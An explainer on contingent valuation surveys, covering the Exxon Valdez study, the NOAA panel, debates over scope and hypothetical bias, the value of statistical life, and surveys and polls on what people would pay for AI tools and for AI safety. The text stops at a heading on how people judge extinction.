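# Contingent Valuation and Willingness to Pay to Reduce AI Catastrophe Risk

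## How a contingent valuation survey works

Contingent valuation is a survey method that economists use to put a money value on things that aren't sold in markets. The survey describes a change, such as a cleaner river or a lower risk of disaster, and asks people what they would pay for it or, more rarely, what they would accept as compensation for going without it. The method is called contingent because the values depend on the change as the survey describes it. Researchers began developing it in the 1960s, mostly for environmental questions, and by 2003 the literature included more than 5,000 papers and studies from over 100 countries.

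No market sells protection from a shared catastrophe. If the chance that a pandemic or advanced AI kills a large share of humanity falls for one person, it falls for everybody, so no seller can charge for reducing it. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on such protection. In the United States, Executive Order 12866, quoted in *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. A benefit with no price is easily left out of that comparison. For AI catastrophe risk, economists have mostly estimated the benefit from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, rather than by asking people about AI directly.

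### What the survey tries to measure

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to go without it. Income limits WTP but not WTA. Someone who earns $40,000 a year cannot pay $10 million to avoid certain death, but may well refuse $10 million to accept it. The correct measure depends on who has the right to the good. If the public already owns a clean coast and a company spoils it, the public's WTA measures its loss.

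People value some things they will never use, and economists call this non-use value, or passive-use value. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* describes people who value an Alaskan wilderness they have never visited and don't plan to visit, perhaps because they want future generations to have it or feel a sense of stewardship. Contingent valuation exists mainly to measure this kind of value, because caring about a distant place usually leaves no records from which an economist could infer a value, as fishing trips and hotel bookings do.

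The value of a statistical life (VSL) is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will pay $100 each for a 1 in 100,000 cut, the VSL is $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $10 million for a change that prevents one death among them on average. The VSL does not measure what a particular person would pay to escape certain death. US agencies use a VSL of roughly $10 million or more.

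### The steps of a survey

Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson wrote the method's standard handbook, *Using Surveys to Value Public Goods* (1989), and then helped run its best-known survey. The steps are easiest to follow with an invented example, such as a national programme to detect new pandemic viruses early.

The interviewer first describes a scenario, including the danger, what the programme would do about it, and how much and for how long it would lower the risk. If the scenario is vague, respondents fill the gaps themselves and end up valuing something else. The interviewer then explains the payment vehicle, which is the way the money would be collected, such as a tax or a higher price. It has to be believable and should be compulsory. If the survey asks for a voluntary donation, a respondent can say yes in the hope that the programme gets started and other people pay for it.

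The survey also needs a decision rule that connects the answers to the outcome. Under the usual rule, the programme goes ahead and every household pays if a majority votes for it. The question is therefore usually put as a referendum, in which each respondent votes yes or no on the programme at one stated cost, and researchers vary that cost at random between respondents. An open question ("what is the most you would pay?") is hard to answer because people rarely put prices on public goods, and a respondent who cares about the cause can name a huge sum without having to pay it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) explain in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* that the referendum format is attractive because, when the government can compel payment, a respondent can do no better than vote yes if the programme is worth the stated cost to them and no if it is not.

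Many surveys add a second vote at a higher or lower cost. This narrows the range for each person's willingness to pay, but it also tends to lower the estimate. A respondent who was first told that the programme costs $60 and is then told $120 may suspect that the government will waste the difference. One who is then told $30 may expect a worse programme. Both suspicions make people more likely to vote no.

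Respondents then answer follow-up questions about why they voted as they did and whether they believed the scenario. These questions also help identify protest answers, where a respondent votes no because they think someone else should pay rather than because they place no value on the programme.

Estimation comes last. Each vote shows only whether a person's WTP lies above or below one figure, so the analyst works from the share voting yes at each cost. Suppose the shares for the virus programme are these:

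| Cost per household | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| $10 | 80% |
| $50 | 55% |
| $100 | 35% |
| $200 | 15% |

Eighty per cent of households would pay the first $10. Fifty-five per cent would pay the next $40 as well, 35% the $50 after that, and 15% the last $100. Adding these up gives

10×0.80 + 40×0.55 + 50×0.35 + 100×0.15 = $62.50.

This is a lower bound on the mean, because it counts a household that would pay $99 as paying $50 and one that would pay $5,000 as paying $200. The median, the cost at which half would vote yes, lies between $50 and $100.

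The analyst estimates the total by multiplying the mean or median willingness to pay by the number of households. With 100 million households, the lower-bound mean gives $6.25 billion and the median gives between $5 billion and $10 billion, so the choice makes little difference here. But suppose the 15% who voted yes at $200 would really have paid $1,000 each. The lower bound on the mean would rise to $182.50 and the total to $18.25 billion, while the median would not change. If the survey's highest price is $200, the responses would be the same in both cases. Cost-benefit analysis uses the mean because it adds up everyone's gains. The median shows what a majority would vote for, and a few very high values cannot distort it. The choice of statistic could therefore determine the result for a programme that some people value enormously, as they may value a cut in the risk of a global catastrophe.

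### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef and released 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, the largest tanker spill in US waters at the time. Later that year a federal appeals court held, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that public bodies could recover lost non-use value as damages. Alaska was preparing to sue Exxon and commissioned a survey to measure the non-use value lost in the spill. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) reported the results to the state's Attorney General, and the 2003 paper published them with further analysis.

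The team spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. It then selected about 1,600 homes at random from across the country and interviewed 1,043 people, a response rate of 75%. The interviews were face to face and lasted about 40 minutes, almost half of which was spent explaining the spill and the proposed programme. Interviewers told people that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that the true toll was probably 75,000 to 150,000, and that the spill threatened no bird species with extinction. Under the programme, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years to prevent or contain a second spill. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the questionnaire.

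When two designs seemed equally sound, the team chose the one likely to produce the lower estimate of willingness to pay. It showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no. Interviewers also read out reasonable grounds for voting no, including that the household might have better uses for the money. Respondents did not know who was paying for the study, and 42% guessed Exxon or the oil companies.

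At $10, 67% voted for the programme, and at $120, 34% did. In between the curve is oddly flat, with 52% in favour at $30 and 51% at $60. The national total depends heavily on which statistic one takes from these votes and the follow-up votes:

| Statistic | Per household | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Median, from a fitted curve | $30 | $2.8 billion |
| Lower-bound mean | $53.60 | $4.87 billion |
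| Mean, from a fitted curve that allows for people who would pay nothing | $79.20 | $7.19 billion |

The 1992 report used the $2.8 billion figure. The higher figures depend heavily on the roughly 9% of households willing to pay more than $250, who account for $22 of the $53.60. All three figures measure willingness to pay (WTP), although the correct measure of the public's loss was willingness to accept compensation (WTA), because the public owned the Sound. Respondents tend to find it implausible that they could sell a public coastline, so the team asked what they would pay to prevent the next spill.

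The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago put the same questionnaire to a national sample two years later and got almost identical estimates. This shows that the survey produces stable answers, but not that people would really have paid. No court tested the figure, because Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion it had spent on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later set up an escort programme much like the one in the survey.

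### The NOAA panel

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write new federal rules for assessing damage from oil spills. NOAA had to decide whether the rules should allow contingent valuation, a method economists were then disputing, some of them at a conference sponsored by Exxon. Its general counsel therefore convened a panel of five economists and a survey researcher, chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel published its conclusions in January 1993 in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993).

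The panel accepted the critics' point that people tend to overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical, and it found some of the evidence of irrational answers hard to explain away. But it rejected the claim that such surveys contain no useful information. It concluded that studies that followed strict guidelines could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". It said "starting point" because it expected judges and juries to weigh a survey against other evidence.

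Most of the guidelines guard against overstatement. The panel wanted WTP questions even where WTA was the correct measure, because people exaggerate the compensation they would need. It wanted the referendum format because voters know it from real ballots and because an open-ended question invites inflated answers. Just before they vote, respondents should hear about substitutes, such as similar coasts that the spill did not touch. They should also be reminded that the money would come out of their other spending. A household might offer $50 to prevent one spill, but paying $50 for every possible spill could use up its income.

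The panel preferred face-to-face interviews and doubted that postal surveys could give reliable values. Mailing lists of the time missed a large part of the population, and people could read the questionnaire before deciding whether to reply, so those who already cared about the subject were more likely to answer. However, respondents may want to please an interviewer. The panel suggested testing for this by having some people drop a written vote into a sealed box.

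The scope test is the guideline most relevant to catastrophe. Arrow and colleagues would judge a survey unreliable if its answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage. Someone who offers the same sum to prevent a small harm and a far larger one may be paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, in which case the sum does not measure the harm. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers and advised against asking one person about several sizes of harm, since almost anyone who compares two harms directly will name a bigger number for the bigger one.

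The Alaska survey already met most of these guidelines, though the panel faulted it for not testing how its photographs affected the answers. Its evidence on scope was indirect. Respondents who expected a second spill to do more damage than the first were willing to pay more, which Carson and colleagues call suggestive. But people who worry more about oil spills may expect worse damage and also offer more money, so a proper test has to randomly assign the size of the harm.

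### What US guidance says now

The main federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis is OMB's Circular A-4, issued in September 2003. OMB replaced it with a new version in November 2023, but in January 2025 an executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. The 2003 text is the current guidance, though Cordes (2026) argues for an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

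That text allows stated-preference studies, which infer values from what people say they would choose, including for non-use values. Other things equal, it directs agencies to prefer revealed-preference data, which come from what people actually buy or do, because real buyers live with the consequences. Its standards for a good survey resemble the panel's and include a clear and pretested description, reminders of budgets and substitutes, a sound sample and a scope test. The preference for real behaviour matters little where no behaviour reveals the value, so a well-made survey on catastrophe risk would be admissible evidence.

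An agency might not use the resulting number. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency decided in January 2026 to stop calculating the economic benefits to human health when it sets air pollution limits. Economists have far more data on those benefits than on any global catastrophe.

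## Tests of whether the answers measure value

Non-use value has no market price to check survey answers against, so researchers have tested whether the answers are consistent with each other, starting with whether people offer to pay more when there is more to save.

### The bird study and the embedding effect

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon paid several economists to examine contingent valuation. One team, led by William Desvousges, went to two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta and asked people about migratory waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. New regulations would require covers over the ponds. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Each person wrote down the most they would pay.

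| Birds saved each year | Mean WTP | Median WTP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Desvousges had expected the survey to pass the test, but the offer per bird falls from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Sampling error does not explain the result. Each mean comes from more than 280 answers and has a standard error of about $8 to $11, so a doubling of willingness to pay (WTP) would have been easy to see.

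The team also asked 1,607 people about a national policy to limit the damage from oil spills. Some read about small spills only and others about all spills, and again people did not offer more for the larger programme. Yes-or-no questions didn't help. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% of people agreed, but only 3% of those who could name their own figure chose $1,000 or more.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported a related problem in 1992. People valued a good much more highly when asked about it alone than when asked about it as part of something larger. In a hypothetical example, a person might offer $40 to clean up one lake but only $50 to clean up every lake in the region, and assign just $5 of that to the first lake. Economists call this the embedding effect. If the effect is large, the lake's measured value depends mostly on how the researcher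 asks about it.

### What consistent preferences would imply

Some readers may think $80 and $88 are reasonable answers, because the first few thousand birds matter most. The economist Peter Diamond argued that this gets the theory backwards. In Diamond (1993), in *Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the value of preventing y deaths in a population of x birds is

WTP(y) = U(x) − U(x − y),

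where U is the value a person puts on having a given number of birds alive. Suppose each bird matters more as birds become scarcer. Then every further death costs at least as much as the one before, and losing 200,000 birds is at least 100 times as bad as losing 2,000. A person who would pay $80 to prevent the smaller loss should pay at least $8,000 to prevent the larger one, before allowing for the limits of income. Diminishing returns would apply if the same number of birds were in danger in every version and the programme saved more or fewer of them. Diamond treats the bird survey as a case where the danger itself grows.

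The adding-up test is a stricter check. Suppose a city could restore a lake and a wood. One group offers $40 for the lake. A second group hears that the lake is already restored and that they have paid $40 towards it, and offers $30 for the wood. A third group, asked about both together, should offer $70. If it offers $45, the three answers can't all come from the same preferences. The second group has to imagine that it already has the lake because a wood may be worth less to people who have a restored lake nearby, and asking about the lake and the wood separately would miss this effect.

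Diamond and Hausman (1994) argued in *Contingent Valuation* that the method should be trusted only if it passes such tests, since there are no market outcomes to compare it with. They knew of no survey that had passed, and concluded that the method was unsuitable for both assessing damages and cost-benefit analysis.

Diamond thought that the answers mainly reflected the "warm glow" of giving the right answer rather than people's preferences. He also suggested that people can be concerned about the environment in general without having preferences about particular lakes or flocks. The warm-glow explanation is less secure than the finding it is meant to explain, which is that answers are insensitive to quantity. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on this insensitivity, with results generally inconsistent with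 warm glow. Baron and Greene favoured an explanation based on prominence, in which people attend to the features that stand out, and quantity may not be one of them.

Diamond and Hausman preferred no number because they thought the survey answers don't measure what the public wants. Congress will decide how much to spend on the environment with or without a survey, and they thought such a figure wouldn't improve its decision. A bad figure can also do harm, because it looks like evidence. But without a figure, officials may treat a benefit as worth nothing. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, adds that they may instead treat it as worth any cost, as when a regulation bans an activity.

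### The dispute over scope

Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaska survey with Richard Carson, replied to the critics in 1994. He and Carson argued that the failures came from badly designed surveys. Carson points out that the bird questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%" of the population in the first version, "less than 1%" in the second and "about 2%" in the third. A professional ecologist might well have treated the three as equally harmless.

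This explains well why the answers were so similar, but not why they were so high. Someone who cares only about the health of the population should offer very little to prevent a harmless loss, yet the average offer was about $80. Someone who cares about each bird should offer far more to save 200,000 than to save a smaller number. Hanemann later repeated the survey in the same kind of setting with losses of 1% and 10% of the population. People offered substantially more to prevent the larger loss, so respondents do take quantity into account when the description makes it matter.

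In a 1997 review, Carson found 30 tests with separate groups in which people offered significantly more for the larger good. Two were large face-to-face surveys, one about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone at Kakadu in Australia. In both, the estimate for the larger good was almost double that for the smaller one. These results refute the claim that scope insensitivity is unavoidable.

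But a survey can pass this kind of test by showing any statistically significant increase, and with a large enough sample even a small increase is significant. The NOAA panel had asked for an adequate response, and Diamond's model requires a response at least proportional to the harm. Carson replies that true values may rise more slowly than the quantity. People may also doubt that a government can deliver a very large programme, and some may like a modest increase in the number of wolves but dislike a big one. These explanations are plausible, but they make the test hard to fail because a defender can explain almost any small response as a real preference. For most environmental goods, nobody has independent knowledge of how large the response should be.

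Carson responds that ordinary purchases also fail the adding-up test. Ian Bateman and colleagues gave students choices about coffee and pizza, which they knew well and bought often, and their values for the parts did not add up to their value for the whole. This result weakens the claim that inconsistency is a special fault of surveys. The test also requires survey respondents to do something odd, which is to imagine having received and paid for one good before valuing another. A government still has to choose between a programme's value as a whole and the sum of its parts, and Carson advises asking about the whole package when that is what the policy would provide.

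### What people say and what they pay

Even consistent answers could all be too high. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Experimenters measure it by offering the same good to two groups and charging only one of them. John List and Craig Gallet pooled such experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in 2005 and found a median ratio of 1.35, so in a typical comparison the hypothetical figure was 35% too high. A few very large ratios pull the average up, so the median is a better guide to the usual error, though the error in a new survey could still be much larger.

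Researchers have several ways to reduce the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. They can warn respondents about the gap before asking the question, a technique known as cheap talk, or count a yes only when the respondent says they are sure of it.

Carson doubts that these experiments have much relevance to a good survey, because the experimenters usually tell the hypothetical group repeatedly that its answers will have no effect. With the economist Theodore Groves, he showed in 2007 that people have a reason to answer truthfully under three conditions:

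- they think there is some chance that the government will take the results into account;
- the government could make them pay if the programme went ahead;
- they face a single take-it-or-leave-it choice that does not affect later offers.

Economists call such a survey consequential, and its incentives are the same as those of a binding referendum.

The result gives respondents a reason to be honest, but someone who has never thought about what a distant coastline is worth to them can be sincere and still make up an answer. The result also depends on respondents believing that the survey matters, which researchers can ask about but not guarantee.

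Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from real behaviour, using data such as travel costs and house prices. The survey values averaged 89% of the others, and the two were well correlated. But Carson notes that published comparisons cluster at ratios close to one or very large, which suggests that researchers have been selective about what they publish. In a few cases, researchers have also run a survey with nearly the same wording as an actual ballot measure. The survey predicted the vote well, though it underestimated support somewhat when they counted "don't know" as no. These checks mostly involve things that people use or vote on locally, so they offer some reassurance about the method in general but much less about a good that nobody uses and few have considered.

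### Why people demand more than they would pay

People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Critics have taken this gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and WTP as another sign that the answers are unreliable, but standard theory predicts a large gap for some goods. If a beach is polluted and there is a clean one next to it, a modest sum makes up for the loss, and WTA will be close to WTP. If money can't buy anything similar, compensation has to be very large, while income still limits WTP. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap for a public good depends largely on how easily other goods can replace it.

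The second reason is psychological. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Both explanations also apply outside surveys. Carson reports that a 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found similar gaps whether or not the choices were hypothetical. The gap is therefore poor evidence against surveys in particular, but it does matter for the size of the estimate. Almost nothing can replace survival, so WTP to reduce the risk of a lethal disaster could be far below the compensation people would demand to accept that risk.

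### The dispute since 2012

Carson argued in 2012 that research had resolved the main objections in the method's favour or shown that they applied to market behaviour too. Hausman reached the opposite conclusion in *Contingent Valuation* (2012), published in the same journal issue. He had been only dubious about the method in 1994, but he now agreed with Diamond, who had already thought it hopeless then. He considered embedding and scope the hardest problems to solve, and believed that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly". He wrote that contingent valuation studies should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solved these problems.

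Hausman would rather rely on experts and the political process. After an oil spill, for example, officials can work out what it would cost to restore the habitat. But that cost doesn't measure what the loss was worth, and some damage cannot be repaired. In its review of the method, the OECD calls Hausman's defence of experts controversial. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered his reading of the evidence in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but did not claim to have settled the debate.

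Both critics and defenders of contingent valuation have had clients with a stake in the results. Exxon funded the bird study and some of Diamond's earlier research, though not his 1993 paper, and Carson has worked for governments, including Alaska's, on damage claims. These ties are a reason to look closely at who designed a test, but they don't show which side is right.

In 2015 Desvousges and two co-authors ran a new adding-up test, which the answers failed. A defender of the method then questioned their data and how they had carried out the survey. Meanwhile, government economists were surveying American households about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One of their planning papers, the Total Value Team's *A Behavioral Model of Voting in Contingent Markets* (2016), addresses the charges of hypothetical bias and warm glow. In 2017 the researchers published an estimate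 that preventing a similar spill was worth $17.2 billion. The method was still used for major damage assessments, and economists still disagreed about the same issues.

*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 120 data sets from 51 articles that used a single yes-or-no question. In 22% of comparisons between neighbouring prices, the share saying yes rose with the price. An average of 23% still said yes at the top price in the analysis, so the data provide little information about the highest values. The lower-bound mean averaged 332 across the data sets, while two other common estimates of the mean averaged more than 1,000. These averages mix currencies, so only the rough comparison between them is useful. Still, a threefold difference from the choice of formula is much bigger than the 35% typical of hypothetical bias. In 52 comparisons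 between groups, the formula also affected whether a difference was statistically significant, and scope tests rely on comparisons of this kind.

### Small probabilities

With birds and lakes, the two sides can argue indefinitely about how much more people ought to pay for more. With small risks of death, the theory gives a definite answer. Let p be a person's risk of dying, w their wealth and u(w) the value of being alive with that wealth, and count death as zero. The most they would pay to cut the risk by a small amount d is approximately

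WTP ≈ d × u(w) ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w)],

where u′(w) is the value of one more dollar. Everything to the right of d stays the same when d changes, so doubling the cut in risk should double the payment. (The terms to the right of d are the person's value of a statistical life, or VSL.) The approximation works as long as the payment is a small part of the person's wealth. Someone who would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk should pay nearly $100 to remove a 2 in 100,000 risk.

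In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham examined whether willingness to pay (WTP) rises with the size of a risk reduction as much as theory requires. They found that most earlier surveys on health risks were poorly designed to answer this question. They repeated one survey that had reported plausible values and found that WTP was seriously insensitive to the size of the reduction. They then ran their own telephone surveys, comparing answers from different people and from the same person. WTP generally rose much less than theory requires for larger reductions.

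This kind of failure directly affects the VSL. If people offer $50 for a cut of 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $5 million. If they also offer $50 for a cut of 1 in 1,000,000, the VSL is $50 million. The researcher could therefore largely determine the VSL by choosing the size of the risk reduction. The problem is greatest for rare disasters, where a realistic policy might change the probability only very slightly.

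One possible cause is that people don't understand small numbers, in which case better explanations should help. Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested visual aids and presented early results at a workshop recorded in EPA's *Proceedings for Session 1* (1999). In their final paper (2001), the better aids, such as a large array of dots, brought the answers close to proportional. Carson cites this work as evidence that graphics improve understanding, and notes that people handle small risks badly in real insurance decisions too.

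Explaining the risks carefully does not always make people's answers proportional to the size of the risk reduction. Alan Krupnick and colleagues used a computer survey with pictures and recorded speech to help 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, understand the risks. They asked what people would pay to cut their risk of death over ten years by 1 in 1,000 and by 5 in 1,000. The smaller cut implied a VSL of about C$3.8 million and the larger one about C$1.2 million, so people offered only about 1.6 times as much for five times the benefit. Both cuts are also much larger, and easier to picture, than one in a million.

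Another approach, called chaining, avoids asking people to price a tiny risk. Respondents first say how much money would make up for a non-fatal injury. They then compare that injury with a chance of death, using probabilities large enough to grasp. The researcher combines the two answers to calculate a value for preventing a death. Each question is easier to answer, but an error in either response carries through to the final figure.

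## Surveys of what AI and AI safety are worth to people

A chatbot is much easier to value than a one-in-a-million change in the risk of death, because people use chatbots, often every day, and have some idea of what they would do without them. The surveys that have put a dollar value on AI cover this kind of benefit, while surveys about the dangers of AI have mostly left out prices.

### The value of access to chatbots

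Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its users gain. Economists call that gain consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the US consumer surplus from generative AI using two online surveys of people who had used it. The surveys had 1,491 usable responses in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

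The researchers asked each person whether they would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for a month in return for a randomly assigned sum of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The question measures willingness to accept (WTA), because respondents already have access. Its exact wording is slightly uncertain, because the main text of the paper uses "all AI tools" but the questionnaire at the end uses "any AI tool". Some respondents may have read the second version as giving up just one tool, in which case they could switch to a rival and would settle for less.

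The researchers fitted a logit curve, which is an S-shaped curve for the chance that a person accepts an offer of p dollars:

Pr(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b ln p)).

The data determine a and b, and b shows how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−a/b). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500. This is the same calculation as for the virus programme earlier, with a smooth curve in place of steps. Multiplying the mean by the number of American users aged 18 to 64 and by 12 months gives

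$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 or $2.27 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper's results table and text give different medians for 2025, so the median rose either more than threefold or about fivefold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the increase is more informative than the level because hypothetical bias probably affects both surveys alike. That is reasonable, but they give no margin of error for the means.

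If every user valued AI as much as the median user does, the annual total would be only about $16 billion. The mean is much higher because a minority value AI very highly. Using the mean rather than the median affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that users receive far more value than companies earn. The $172 billion total is 12 times consumers' worldwide spending on generative AI, an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, but a total based on the median would be about equal to that spending.

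The survey contains little information about the highest values. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that their total may be too low, since 12% of respondents refused even $500, but it is hard to tell by how much. The published mean and median imply that b is about 0.41, and whenever b is below 1, the area under this curve grows without limit as the cap rises. With a cap of $1,000, the same curve would give a mean of about $200 and a total of nearly $280 billion. However, the curve may already be too high near $500, since it implies that 17% or 18% of people would refuse that amount and only 12% did. Nearly half of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500.

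The sample could also push the figure up. It was drawn from an online panel, and people who answer surveys online may use AI more than other users. The median value among regular users was about $37 a month higher than among infrequent users.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only what users gain from current AI tools. It would leave out AI companies' profits and effects on other people, good or bad, such as faster scientific discovery or a loss of expertise. A person who refuses $100 to give up a chatbot for a month has not said whether companies should build more powerful systems, so the $172 billion does not measure the benefit society would lose by slowing AI development.

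### Quitting alone and quitting together

The chatbot survey asked people about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. Their answers could be very different if everyone gave it up together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found such a difference for social media in experiments with college students. On average, students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram by themselves, but they would have paid for other students at their university to leave along with them. The economists call this a collective trap, in which each user gains from the product when others use it, but users as a group would be better off without it.

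Chatbots could partly be the same kind of trap. Suppose an office worker demands $100 to give up AI for a month because her colleagues would get more done than she would. If she would also pay $20 for the whole office to give it up, the usual method records a $100 gain from a product she would rather did not exist. Almost half of the respondents in the chatbot survey used AI for work, and they tended to value it more. But 83% used it to look for information, and a person who wants a recipe loses little when a neighbour has one too. The trap probably explains some, but not most, of the value of chatbots. Researchers could test this by asking a second group about a month in which nobody had access.

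### Bids for subscriptions

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then bid the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. The researchers told them that a computer would pick one model at random, and that anyone who had bid at least what that model cost to provide would get a subscription at that cost.

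These rules give people a reason to bid what a model is worth to them. Someone who values a model at $4 but bids $7 might have to pay $6 for it, and if they bid $2 they might miss a chance to buy it for $3. Nobody bought anything, however, because the researchers could not provide any subscriptions. Participants learned this only in the debriefing, so they still had a reason to bid carefully, though the paper describes the bids as hypothetical.

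The mean bid was $2.96 a week, or about $13 a month, which is roughly a tenth of the mean in the chatbot survey. Zero bids made up 18% of the total. The two means measure different things, because PRISM-X participants were bidding for one more model, usually a small one, and could keep using every chatbot they already had. The $10 limit also ruled out very high bids. The median bid was $2.50 a week, or about $11 a month. This is close to the median in the chatbot survey, but that may be a coincidence.

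The four models ranked in the same order by bid as by rating, and people offered $0.43 a week more for the model they liked best than for the unmodified one. But people who scored higher on a test of how the payment worked bid less, which suggests that some of the higher bids came from confusion.

### Support without a price

No published survey appears to ask people what they would pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and no published choice experiment appears to offer them that reduction at different prices. The best-known dollar figures, such as those in Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, come from the value that policymakers place on a life. The closest surveys are opinion polls.

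Polls find a great deal of support for AI safety measures. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 78% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

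None of these answers measures willingness to pay (WTP). A poll that mentions no cost to the respondent gives at most the share who would vote yes at a price of zero. If 86% of people want an off switch that costs them nothing, the average person's WTP for it could be $5 or $5,000. Support also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

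Some polls include a sacrifice. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. That loss would fall on the country, and it has no dollar value. Another study, described in IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, measured support for spending 10% of US GDP on averting a global risk. Because it used a single price, it can't show how support changes as the cost rises.

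Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a choice experiment that showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. This result can't be converted into money because the proposals didn't vary in cost. If they had also carried a tax, and each extra $10 had made people 2 points less likely to choose one, putting safety first would have been worth $60 to people, because a $60 tax would have cancelled its 12-point advantage.

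Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment to measure what cost savings or performance improvements people would require before accepting AI judges or autonomous weapons. The experiment concerns delegating decisions to AI, not the risk of catastrophe.

### Asking about the whole economy

Macroeconomists have already asked the public to value something on this scale. Georgarakos, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation?*, asked people in 13 countries how much of their spending they would give up to eliminate economic booms and recessions. The average answer was about 6%. Robert Lucas had calculated in 2003, from a model of how people value steady consumption, that the gain was worth only hundredths of 1%. The survey average is around 100 times his estimate, and a survey on AI risk could differ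 just as much from the existing calculations.

There are some good reasons to take the answers seriously. People offered more in countries with a more volatile history and when their own income was more exposed to recessions. When the researchers asked Americans to explain their answers, about a third described a trade-off between spending less and having a stable economy, and only about 2% said they had guessed.

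Other results look more like the failures in environmental surveys. About 45% of answers were multiples of five, which suggests that people were unsure. The trend across countries implies that people would give up 2.2% of their spending even in a country with no volatility to remove. Answers also changed little when the researchers described the worst economic swings of the past 30 years instead of typical ones. When they asked for a monthly fee in dollars instead of a percentage, the average was $193, about 4% of a typical household's spending. A survey about AI should probably use dollars, since people pay taxes and bills that way.

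The result most relevant to catastrophe risk comes from a follow-up survey in the United States. Some respondents were asked what they would pay for a programme that would stabilise the economy for every household except their own. They offered 5.8% of their spending, compared with 6.4% when they would benefit too. Georgarakos and colleagues take this as evidence of altruism, and add that people may give because they expect others to do the same for them. Diamond would probably call it warm glow. Either way, self-interest explains little of the amount offered, so a survey about a threat to everyone could produce values far above what people would pay for their own safety.

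### How people judge extinction

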